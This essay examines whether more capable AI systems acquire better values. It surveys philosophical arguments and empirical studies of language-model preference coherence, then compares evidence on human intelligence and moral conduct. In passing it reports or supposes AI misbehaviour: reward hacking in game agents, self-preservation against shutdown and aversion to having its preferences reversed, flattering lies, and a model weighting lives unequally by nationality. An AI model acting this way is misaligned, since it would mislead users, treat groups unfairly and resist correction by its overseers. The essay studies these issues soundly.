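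A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) points out that Kant's argument would also be limited to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and that a machine could be extremely good at getting results without having any of these. Nobody knows whether a language model that writes "let me reconsider whether this is right" is stepping back from a desire in Korsgaard's sense. If it is only producing the kind of text that people write when they step back, the argument does not apply to it.

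### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes the pain is as bad for him as it would be for anyone. Most people find this preference irrational. If they are right, some preferences are irrational in themselves, however well someone plans to satisfy them, and perhaps making paperclips at the cost of human lives is another example. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on a web forum, suggests that a machine vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would recognize that such goals are irrational.

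Bostrom replies that a preference can be irrational without being unintelligent. Parfit's man could predict and plan very well, and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, yet lack some further sensitivity to what there is reason to want. Bostrom argues that a machine's skill at achieving its goals matters most for predicting what it will do, whatever else philosophers require of a rational agent.

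But Parfit's man may not be a good planner. Petersen discusses Hortense, a character Street invented to examine the case. She books surgery for next Tuesday and saves, say, $100 by refusing the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. To stop herself, she might have to pay thugs $500 to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Hortense is bad at planning even by Bostrom's standard, because her goals change twice a week and she keeps having to work against herself. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell, 2009) describes her earlier and later selves as in effect at war.

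Street also describes a version of future-Tuesday indifference that makes sense. If a creature changed every Tuesday so that it still felt pain but didn't mind it, the creature would be reasonable to book its operations for Tuesdays. Petersen agrees, and says that such a creature consistently avoids distress.

The example is therefore a poor guide to machines that want to make paperclips. Hortense's preference looks foolish largely because it is self-defeating, whereas such a machine keeps wanting paperclips from one day to the next. Caring about the day of the week may still be irrational when it causes no conflict, because the day makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and the same may be true of caring about paperclips. But that is a claim about what really matters, so it leads back to the realist argument and the question of why a machine that learned this truth would act on it.

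### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise a common argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to question one's own goals. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, as it does for Bostrom.

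Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program resembles an extreme version of the soldier. It considers nothing beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this far beyond its game could not also consider whether winning matters, or whether a promise is worth keeping.

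Häggström answers that the machine could ask all these things, but that considering a claim is different from accepting it. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence makes it less likely to believe so. Suppose a Go machine asks whether killing everyone would have negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means the number of games it wins, the correct answer is no. On this view, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because the machine's thoughts about bribery, promises and its own goals can all help it win.

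That reply depends on the machine judging everything by its present goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not recognise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals of this kind, which the realist argument, if sound, would disprove.

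Müller and Cannon emphasise that people seem to change their goals after thinking about them. Häggström attributes this to confusion, since people who are unsure what they want try out different aims and let others influence them. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to breathe, which nobody reasons their way out of. Neither explanation fits every case comfortably. For example, someone who gives up a career to care for refugees may be quite clear about what they used to want.

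Müller and Cannon are right that a machine with general intelligence could question its goals. A language model that learned from human writing may be more like a person who is unsure what they want than like a single-minded paperclip maker. But Müller and Cannon's argument does not show that a machine that questioned its goals would change them for the better. People have reasoned their way into cruel beliefs as well as out of them. Müller and Cannon also allow that a machine might see that its goals are wrong and lack any motive to change them, though they think this possibility needs a defence.

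### Learning what one's own goals are

Petersen argues that a superintelligent machine might become ethical while working out what its goal is. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody could ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its goal.

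Petersen sees a puzzle in the idea that a machine could learn its final goal. Learning requires a standard of success. If the standard is some further goal, that further goal was the machine's final goal all along. If there is no standard, the machine has changed its goal arbitrarily and learned nothing. Petersen proposes that the machine could aim for coherence, adjusting its beliefs, its plans and the possible versions of its goal until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed.

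A plan works only if the planner's later selves carry it out. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no clear boundary between a later self and a distinct descendant that pursues the same goal. Petersen thinks the machine will therefore identify with a continuing purpose more than with any one body or program. It will notice that this continuity also extends back to the people who designed it, so it will ask why they wanted paperclips, and make useful ones. The designers' goals connect with other people's in the same way, and a machine that tried to reconcile everyone's goals would be doing something very like ethics.

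The argument's weak point is inferring that there is no important difference because there is no sharp line. No sharp line separates hills from mountains, but Everest is still a mountain. A machine could count its copies as part of itself and leave its designers out. It could also understand exactly what its designers wanted without wanting the same thing, just as people understand that evolution shaped their sexual desires to produce children and still use contraception. Coherence doesn't favour including everyone's goals, because a machine can also resolve a conflict with other people's goals by ignoring those goals.

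Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be highly ethical. An argument with many plausible steps can easily have odds this low. For example, six independent steps that are each 82% likely have about a 30% chance (0.82^6) of all being true. Petersen also allows that the argument would not apply if someone could specify a simple goal exactly, such as making objects of one precise shape and alloy, because the machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal.

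Language models fit Petersen's starting point quite well, since nobody writes out their values line by line. But developers shape those values by adjusting the models' parameters, and a model's own search for coherence is at most part of what determines them.

### Whether moral learning comes with other learning

Dung borrows the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that moral learning is tied to learning in general. Railton points to psychopaths, who have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If the two kinds of learning are entangled, developers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general problem-solving ability.

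Dung doubts that the link extends to goals. He thinks reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect goals and abilities to vary independently, because developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward. Some game-playing programs, for example, have become highly skilled at circling endlessly to collect points without playing the game as its designers intended.

This is good evidence about narrow skills, but Dung leaves open whether it extends to broad ones. Perhaps only certain kinds of reward can produce a machine that handles a wide range of real tasks. If so, broad ability would put some limits on a machine's goals, though not necessarily moral limits. Dung also warns that the evidence may not apply to systems that learn in other ways, such as by imitation.

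### What each argument would establish

In their strongest forms, the realist and Kantian arguments would guarantee good values, but only in agents that reason well enough, and nobody knows how well that is. A chatbot that has just learned to solve harder equations might be far below that threshold, and its values could get worse over many versions before it got there. A user would therefore learn little from the guarantee about whether this year's model has better values than last year's.

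An uncertain guarantee still raises the probability of good values for a machine that is known to be above the threshold. Suppose someone gives the realist argument a 12.5% chance of being sound, and would otherwise give the machine a 50% chance of good values. The total is

0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.5 ≈ 0.56

so the argument raises the probability from 50% to about 56%.

Railton's argument would raise the probability more directly, and for ordinary systems too, because it holds that systems normally acquire moral sensitivity as they learn. Petersen's would do so for machines that have to reason about what their goals are. Häggström, drawing on a suggestion by Armstrong, raises another possibility, that a machine repeatedly revising its goals could settle on only a limited number of them. Capability would then rule out some goals, but which of the remaining ones the machine reached would depend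 on the goals its developers gave it at the start. None of these arguments shows how much more often capability gains come with good changes in values than with bad ones, which a user would need to know.

The other arguments would establish less. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, a good reasoner can discover that everyone's welfare matters equally. If Parfit is right, it can recognise that some goals are foolish, and if Müller and Cannon are right, it can ask whether its own goals are foolish. These are forms of moral knowledge, or abilities that could lead to it. A chatbot could have all of them, explain correctly why a comforting lie is wrong, and still tell one because its training had rewarded answers that please people.

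## What consistency shows about values

A more modest case for trusting a better reasoner does not depend on moral truths or on Kant. Everyone's moral views contain factual errors and contradictions. A person or AI system that reasons better will make fewer of these errors and notice more of the contradictions, so its views should improve. This argument is stronger for factual errors than for contradictions. Correcting a false belief often improves a moral judgment in a way that other people can trace. Removing a contradiction makes a set of views consistent, but it can also make them worse.

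### Errors of fact

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is all right to leave a caught fish gasping in a bucket while they go on fishing. The old version says yes, for these reasons:

1. It is wrong to cause an animal pain for the sake of a small convenience.
2. Fish feel no pain.
3. So it is fine to leave the fish in the bucket.

The new version is more accurate about the research on fish. It concludes that they probably do feel pain and advises killing the fish quickly. Both versions accept the first premise, so the new advice is better by the old version's own standard.

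Users can check the evidence on whether fish feel pain, whatever they think about ethics. They can also ask the new version what it would advise if fish felt nothing. If it returns to the old answer, the belief about pain probably explains the change. If it still objects to the bucket, something else has changed too, and the research on fish is no reason to trust that other change.

But the correction helps only because preventing pain was already one of the chatbot's goals. A system with the goal of causing as much suffering as it easily could would have ignored fish while it classed them as unable to feel pain. If the same good reasoning corrected that mistake, the system would start harming them. If models trained on human writing usually pick up fairly decent values, as Heylighen expects, then correcting their factual mistakes will usually do good.

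### Contradictions

Contradictions are harder to repair, because consistency alone does not determine what to change. Suppose the chatbot makes three judgements:

1. It is wrong to make a dog suffer for a slightly tastier meal.
2. It is fine to make a pig suffer for a slightly tastier meal.
3. Dogs and pigs do not differ in any way that matters here.

A chatbot might judge that cruelty to dogs is wrong, that cruelty to pigs is acceptable, and that there is no relevant difference between the two animals. These judgements cannot all be true. There are eight ways to accept or reject them, and logic rules out only two. One is accepting all three. The other is accepting the third and rejecting the first two, which would make cruelty to pigs wrong and cruelty to dogs acceptable, with no relevant difference between them. If the chatbot gives up its judgement about pigs, it will object to a good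 deal of farming. If it gives up its judgement about dogs, it will not object to cruelty to either animal. It could also keep both judgements and look for a relevant difference, such as the bonds people form with dogs. Each change removes the contradiction completely, but the first two lead to opposite values.

Most people will prefer the first repair because they care about animals. A model needs reasoning skill to notice the contradiction, but that skill does not determine which judgement it gives up. A reasoner usually keeps the judgements it holds most firmly, and for a language model, training largely determines which those are. If a developer has rewarded answers that approve of ordinary farming, the model is more likely to give up its judgement about dogs.

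A repair can also add mistakes. Suppose exactly one of the three judgements is wrong. A reasoner that reverses the wrong one has no mistakes left. A reasoner that reverses one of the other two keeps the original mistake and adds a second. If p is the probability of reversing the wrong judgement, then

expected number of mistakes afterwards = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2(1 − p)

which is lower than the one mistake it started with only if p is above 50%. Choosing at random gives p = 1/3, and an average of 1.33 mistakes. The reasoner is now perfectly consistent and, on average, further from the truth. To do better, it needs some ability to tell which judgement is wrong, and that is the ability in question.

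### Where reflection ends

Perhaps longer reflection would settle such conflicts. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. The idealised version might know all the relevant facts, imagine them vividly and hold no contradictory views. On this view, as on Street's, people can be wrong about what to value even if there are no independent moral truths. The view also seems to give better reasoning a clear aim, which is to work out what the idealised version would value.

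Joe Carlsmith doubts that ideal reflection would lead a person to a single set of values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors in logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert them too must decide whether their ideal reflection should include reading it. The book looks like brainwashing to them before they read it and like a revelation afterwards. Order may matter as well, since someone who reads the Stoics before meeting a persuasive libertarian may end up with different values from someone who meets the libertarian first.

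If Hume was right that people cannot work out what to want for its own sake from facts about the world, then they could not do so even if they knew every fact. People also cannot identify the right way to reflect by asking which way they would choose after ideal reflection. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

A chatbot's approval of its new values is also weak evidence that they are better, because it would probably approve of them even if training had made them worse. Similarly, a process that turned someone into a paperclip maximiser would probably leave them grateful for it, because it would lead to more paperclips.

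Carlsmith also imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which it can describe only as a bit like happiness. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass. He cannot tell whether the other version has discovered something precious or has just become alien to him. A user who gets a strange moral answer from a very capable AI is in much the same position.

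Reflection can still rule out some projects while leaving a wide choice among the rest. Carlsmith thinks he would be making a mistake if he devoted his life to eating bricks or torturing cats, because hardly any plausible idealised version of himself would do so. A model trained on human writing probably won't reason its way to eating bricks either, but it could settle on any of several incompatible views about eating meat, or about how much strangers matter compared with friends.

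### Measuring coherence in language models

Researchers can measure how well a model's preferences fit together without deciding whether those preferences are good. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the events in pairs to 18 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and five proprietary ones, and asked each model to answer only "A" or "B" to show which event it preferred. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the events in half of them, because some models tend to pick the same letter whatever it stands for.

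They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers expressing how much the model values each event, that would explain its choices. They used a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in the 1920s for human judgements. It assumes that an event's utility varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing event x over event y is then

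P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two means are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the fraction is 1 / √1 = 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the better event 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it should choose each event half the time.

With 500 events there are 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used about 9,000 of them to estimate the means and variances, then tested whether these predicted the model's choices on other pairs. If a model answered at random, utilities would predict those choices little better than guessing. The utilities estimated for GPT-4o predicted 92.0% of the held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that chose at random.

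Across the models, this accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects (a correlation of about 0.76). More capable models also had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a coffee mug, and the mug to the kayak. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but in the largest models the rate fell below 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

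These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the results are good evidence that their preferences had some structure and were not random, though not that the preferences were good. If a model had made the opposite choice every time, each mean μ would change sign, but the formula would fit exactly as well and there would be just as many cycles. The reversed model would therefore score the same for coherence, even though it might prefer an asteroid strike to a fall in global poverty.

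### What the coherent preferences contained

To judge whether the preferences were good, one has to look at their content. Mazeika and colleagues found a mixture. They rated events by how much power each would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which relies on force, from other kinds. More capable models tended to dislike coercive power more, with a correlation of about −0.64 between MMLU scores and liking for it. That is reassuring, although a few capable models still rated it highly. Liking for other kinds of power was moderate and showed no clear trend.

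More capable models also tended to be more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed. The researchers found this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two events had flipped, and measuring how much the model disliked each flip. Whether this aversion is bad depends on the preferences, since it would protect good values from tampering but also bad values from correction. The models were only evaluating described futures, and the researchers say the result does not show that models actively resist changes to their values.

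The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for that country. Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate between their lives. GPT-4o's calculated rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

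The exact ratio deserves some caution. Along one of these curves, ten times as many lives add only about 2.3 × a to the utility, so a fairly small gap between two countries' curves produces a ratio of ten to one. The ratio also depends on how the question is asked. Rewording it makes GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities much weaker, and letting models reason before they answer brings the weights much closer to equal. But when the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) used a similar method on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, only one was roughly egalitarian across race and sex.

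More capable models also had more similar preferences to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' developers trained them on much of the same text. If so, the models could agree even where that text is mistaken, and their agreement wouldn't show that they were all approaching the moral truth, as a moral realist might hope.

In a last experiment, the researchers changed a model's preferences. They used another language model to simulate panels of American citizens from census profiles, then trained a small Llama model to match the panels' choices. Its agreement with the panels on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The experiment used one small model and simulated panels, but it suggests that a developer can replace much of what a model prefers while leaving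 it nearly as likely to act on its preferences.

### Preferences on a ladder

Many philosophers think that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices shows little, because it is easy to do. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) propose the harder test of checking whether preferences extend sensibly to altered cases. For example, someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

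The researchers took statements from the earlier study and built a seven-step ladder around each, with the original statement as the fourth step, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. To give an invented example, a ladder might run from a patient who survives an illness in constant pain to a patient who recovers completely. An AI model wrote the ladders and people revised the faulty ones. A second AI model then checked whether the steps were in a sensible order, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

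The researchers then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times. For each ladder and rival statement, this gives seven win rates, the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's version. They count the model as coherent on that set only if the win rate never falls as the steps improve:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

If a model chooses the fourth step over a rival 50% of the time and the better fifth step only 48% of the time, the whole set fails. Each model produces 3,000 such sets, and its score is the percentage that pass.

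The average score across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, and the best was 80.1%. Bigger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%. Switching on reasoning, so that the model wrote out its thinking before choosing, raised the score in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways:

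| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | +32.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | +20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | +4.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | +2.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | −8.8 |

The large gains all come from one family of models, and GLM-4.5 became less coherent when it reasoned. Still, the GPT-5.4 results are fairly direct evidence that reasoning can make choices more consistent, because the researchers compared each model with itself.

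The gains also varied by subject. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out an order the model already has and does little where the training text is full of real disagreement. If they are right, reasoning would help least with disputed questions, where people most want help. The evidence is thin, though, because only one ladder concerned religion and four concerned life and species.

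### Why the two tests can disagree

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with capability, while Ajayi and colleagues found that it does not rise steadily with size. The results differ partly because the two studies score coherence differently. Mazeika and colleagues give credit for every choice the utilities predict, whereas Ajayi and colleagues fail an entire ladder comparison for one small drop. If each of the six steps up a ladder had a 92% chance of being in order, independently of the rest, only about 61% of the comparisons would pass (0.92^6). A model that chooses one step over the rival in 18 of 20 trials and the next step in 17 fails, even though it clearly prefers both to the rival and has no preference cycle.

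By less strict measures, the newer models also have orderly preferences. A line that only rises or only falls explains about 93% of the variation in a typical set of win rates. On about 95% of ladders, knowing the step helped predict held-out choices. So both studies found preferences with a clear overall direction, and the ladders also revealed small local failures.

The ladders are also harder. Most people could rank a kayak, a house and an asteroid strike without contradicting themselves, but might waver over two nearly identical recoveries from an illness. Still, the failures don't seem to be just a fault in the test, because when the researchers asked models to compare two steps of a ladder directly, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. A model is inconsistent if it agrees that the fifth step is better than the fourth but chooses the fifth less often against the same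 alternative. Ajayi and colleagues grant that some steps may still be too alike for a model to tell apart.

Their strict score has a weakness in the other direction, because a model can pass without distinguishing between the steps at all. If it always prefers the rival, all seven win rates are zero, so they never fall. Sometimes that is the right answer, since a rival can be better than every step. But it means that more decisive answers can raise the score without any better sense of order. Opus 4.6, which had the top score, had notably flat win rates and the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically clear rise. Reasoning also lowered that share in all three GPT-5.4 models, from 86% to 77% in Nano's case. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore reflect greater decisiveness.

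The studies also cover different ranges of capability. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from the very small to the best of 2024. The claim that size does not help rests mainly on three members of the GPT-5.4 family, and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate. Very weak models may have inconsistent preferences, while among stronger ones other parts of training matter more than size. One result tentatively supports this. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text scored 10.1%, against 79.5% for the post-trained version with reasoning off, although the researchers had to score the two versions by different methods.

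The ladder test, unlike the count of cycles, assumes something about what is good, because somebody has to decide which end of the ladder is the top. A model that always preferred the more painful recovery would be consistent but would fail most comparisons. A high score therefore shows some agreement with ordinary preferences, such as wanting patients to suffer less. Few people would dispute those preferences, so a high score is only weak evidence of how a model will judge disputed questions.

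### What a gain in coherence is good for

Greater coherence makes a system more predictable. Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting an agent requires its values to be both reasonable and coherent, because without coherence its good choices in one situation are weak evidence of what it will do in the next. Coherence alone doesn't make values reasonable, but it makes it much easier to test whether they are.

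To see how, imagine that half of all models behave well in some situation, and a tester wants to know how they will behave in another. Coherent models have a 95% chance of behaving in the second situation as they did in the first, whether that was well or badly. Less coherent models have a 60% chance. Before any testing, the chance that a model will behave well in the second situation is

coherent: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50

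less coherent: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50

so learning that a model is coherent is no reason to expect better behaviour. But once a model has behaved well in the first situation, the chance of good behaviour in the second is 95% if it is coherent and 60% if it is not. If it behaved badly, the chances are 5% and 40%. Coherence makes good test results more reassuring and bad ones more worrying. (This assumes that the tests measure what models do. Both studies of coherence mostly measured which outcomes models said they preferred, and conduct may not follow.)

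Consistency can make bad values more harmful. If a hospital's AI system weighed patients' lives erratically, its terrible mistakes would harm different people at different times. A system that consistently gave patients of one nationality a tenth of the weight it gave others would harm the same group every day. However, an auditor could find the pattern in its mistakes, and the developer could then try to correct the underlying preference.

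## Intelligence and moral conduct in people

Researchers have compared people's intelligence with both their behavior and their stated preferences. Those who expect smarter AI to be more moral often cite this evidence. More intelligent people behave somewhat better on several measures, but some of the reasons may not apply to AI.

### Giving, voting and greener cars

The largest study, *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025), covers about 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men. A news report, Petrova's *Intelligence predicts charitable giving and voting in massive Swedish study* (2026), drew new attention to it in October 2026. The men took a test of logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for compulsory military service. Decades later, the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson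 checked public records to see whether the men had given to charity, had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and lived in a household with a car that ran on electricity, ethanol or another alternative fuel.

Men who scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 IQ points) were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have such a car, according to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025). These relative increases can sound larger than they are. In a working version of the paper, Elinder and Erixson (2023) put the increase in giving at 7.1 percentage points. Their figures imply that about 17% of all the men made a recorded gift, compared with about 24% of those one standard deviation above average.

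The result can be put in terms of odds. Men who score above average are typically about 0.8 standard deviations above it, so roughly 23.0% of them made a recorded gift, against 17.3% of all men. The likelihood ratio is

(0.230 / 0.770) / (0.173 / 0.827) ≈ 1.4

so learning that a man scored above average is weak evidence that he gave to charity.

Part of this link comes from family background, since bright children tend to have bright parents, who may also teach them to give and vote. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared 5,890 pairs of male twins to see whether the twin with the higher score behaved differently from his brother. They also adjusted for a personality score from enlistment. Among the twins as a group, a score one standard deviation higher went with 7.6 points more giving and 12.9 points more voting. Between brothers, the figures fell to 4.7 and 4.8 points. What the brothers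 shared, together with personality, thus accounts for nearly 40% of the link with giving and over 60% of the link with voting. The evidence for the link with cars is weaker, because the difference between brothers was not statistically significant in the published version, as Petrova reports in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (2026).

Higher pay does not seem to explain the rest, but education explains part of it. This matters because a bright boy who stays at school longer also hears more about civic duty. *Learning to give* (2026), a study of siblings in Wisconsin, similarly reports that people whose genes predicted more years of education were more likely to donate blood and give to charity, and that the family environment also contributed to the link between education and such behaviour.

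The records omit many acts of kindness. A gift counted only if it was at least 200 kronor, about $20, and the donor gave the charity a personal identity number. Someone who put coins in a collecting tin or spent weekends repairing a neighbour's roof would count as giving nothing. Elinder and Erixson acknowledge that less intelligent people may be just as helpful in ways the study did not measure.

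Violent crime is a clearer measure of moral conduct than car ownership. *Is the association between general cognitive ability and violent crime caused by family-level confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) followed 700,514 Swedish men and found that those with lower test scores were more likely to have a conviction for a violent crime. Some of the difference could arise because clever offenders are harder to catch, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

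### Cooperation that pays

Laboratory games can help show why intelligent people cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave university students a test of visual patterns and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Within each group, pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another.

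A match therefore lasted four rounds on average. Suppose a student's partner cooperates until the student defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. The student can expect

cooperating throughout: 4 × 48 = 192 points

defecting throughout: 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 points

so the 2 points gained by defecting in the first round cost far more later. If the partner always defects, a student who opens with cooperation and then defects earns 13 points less than one who defects from the start. Cooperation is the better bet if more than 13 / (13 + 67), or about 16%, of partners are willing to cooperate.

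At first, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. With practice, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. The lower scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them the 2 points but lost their partner's trust. This was a mistake even for a selfish player. In the late matches, 44% of the lower scorers always defected, although they would have earned more by cooperating with partners who cooperated.

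The advantage of the higher scorers largely disappeared when Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%. Matches then lasted only two rounds on average, and cooperating was the better choice only if at least 38% of partners were willing to cooperate. Apart from one unusual session, cooperation was similarly low in both groups. The groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. By contrast, more agreeable students, who tend to be trusting and considerate, cooperated more from the first round, though that difference faded.

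These results suggest that intelligence helped the students see what was in their interest. Andis Sofianos, one of the researchers, says in Heidelberg University's *Is it all a question of intelligence?* (2019) that intelligent people cooperate when they can see the long-term benefit, and are not more cooperative by nature.

How much people cooperate also depends on their partners. In a later experiment with 214 people, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), people with lower intelligence scores cooperated more and earned more in mixed groups than in groups of other low scorers. Higher scorers earned somewhat less in mixed groups and were slower to forgive a defection. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that cooperation fell when players learned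 each other's scores, and that higher scorers had less trust in less able partners.

The dictator game is a better test of kindness because generosity brings nothing back. One player divides some money with a stranger, who has no say. Elinder and Erixson list nine earlier laboratory studies of intelligence and giving that used either this game or games in which players contribute to a common fund. More intelligent people gave less in four of the studies and more in three, and the other two showed no link. The Swedish records are much larger and concern real life, but these experiments offer little support for the idea that intelligence makes people generous when they have nothing to gain.

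### Whether reflection makes people selfish

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, argues that people are generous by instinct and selfish once they have had time to think. In one experiment, people in groups of four each decided how much money to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. People who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least that long.

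Twenty-one laboratories repeated this experiment under a plan they had published in advance (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017). Among all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. But about two thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time rule, as the original study did, people under time pressure contributed about 10 points more than those who had to wait.

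That larger figure is probably misleading. Suppose people who find the game confusing both answer slowly and contribute little. Leaving out slow answers then removes many low contributors from the group under time pressure, but hardly anyone from the group that had to wait. The group under time pressure will look more generous even if the deadline didn't change what anyone gave. The replication therefore gives no good reason to think that a few seconds of reflection make people more selfish, and it doesn't show that reflection makes them kinder.

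### Moral reasoning and behaviour

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied how moral reasoning develops by asking people about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. He scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts, and described six stages in which people appeal first to punishment, then to what they will get in return, other people's approval, law and social order, rights and fair agreements, and finally universal principles. People with greater verbal ability tend to score higher on a later written test based on these ideas. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) argued that the test measures little else, which its designers disputed. Augusto Blasi reviewed about 75 studies in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), and most of them linked more advanced reasoning with better behaviour. The links were usually modest, however, so a high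 score mainly shows that someone can give sophisticated reasons.

If skill in moral reasoning improved behaviour much, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combines 17 measures of behaviour, including whether professors vote, answer emails from students, give blood and leave rubbish behind at conferences. Ethicists fell short of the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 against them. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries.

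The ethicists' expertise showed in what they said. In a survey of 573 professors, they held stricter views than their colleagues on several questions, above all on eating meat:

| Group | Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

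Ethicists were three times as likely as professors in other fields to call eating meat bad, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it recently. Their views may have had some effect, since 27% of ethicists said they never ate meat, compared with 14% of the other professors. Later research in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists behaved much like other professors, except that they ate less meat.

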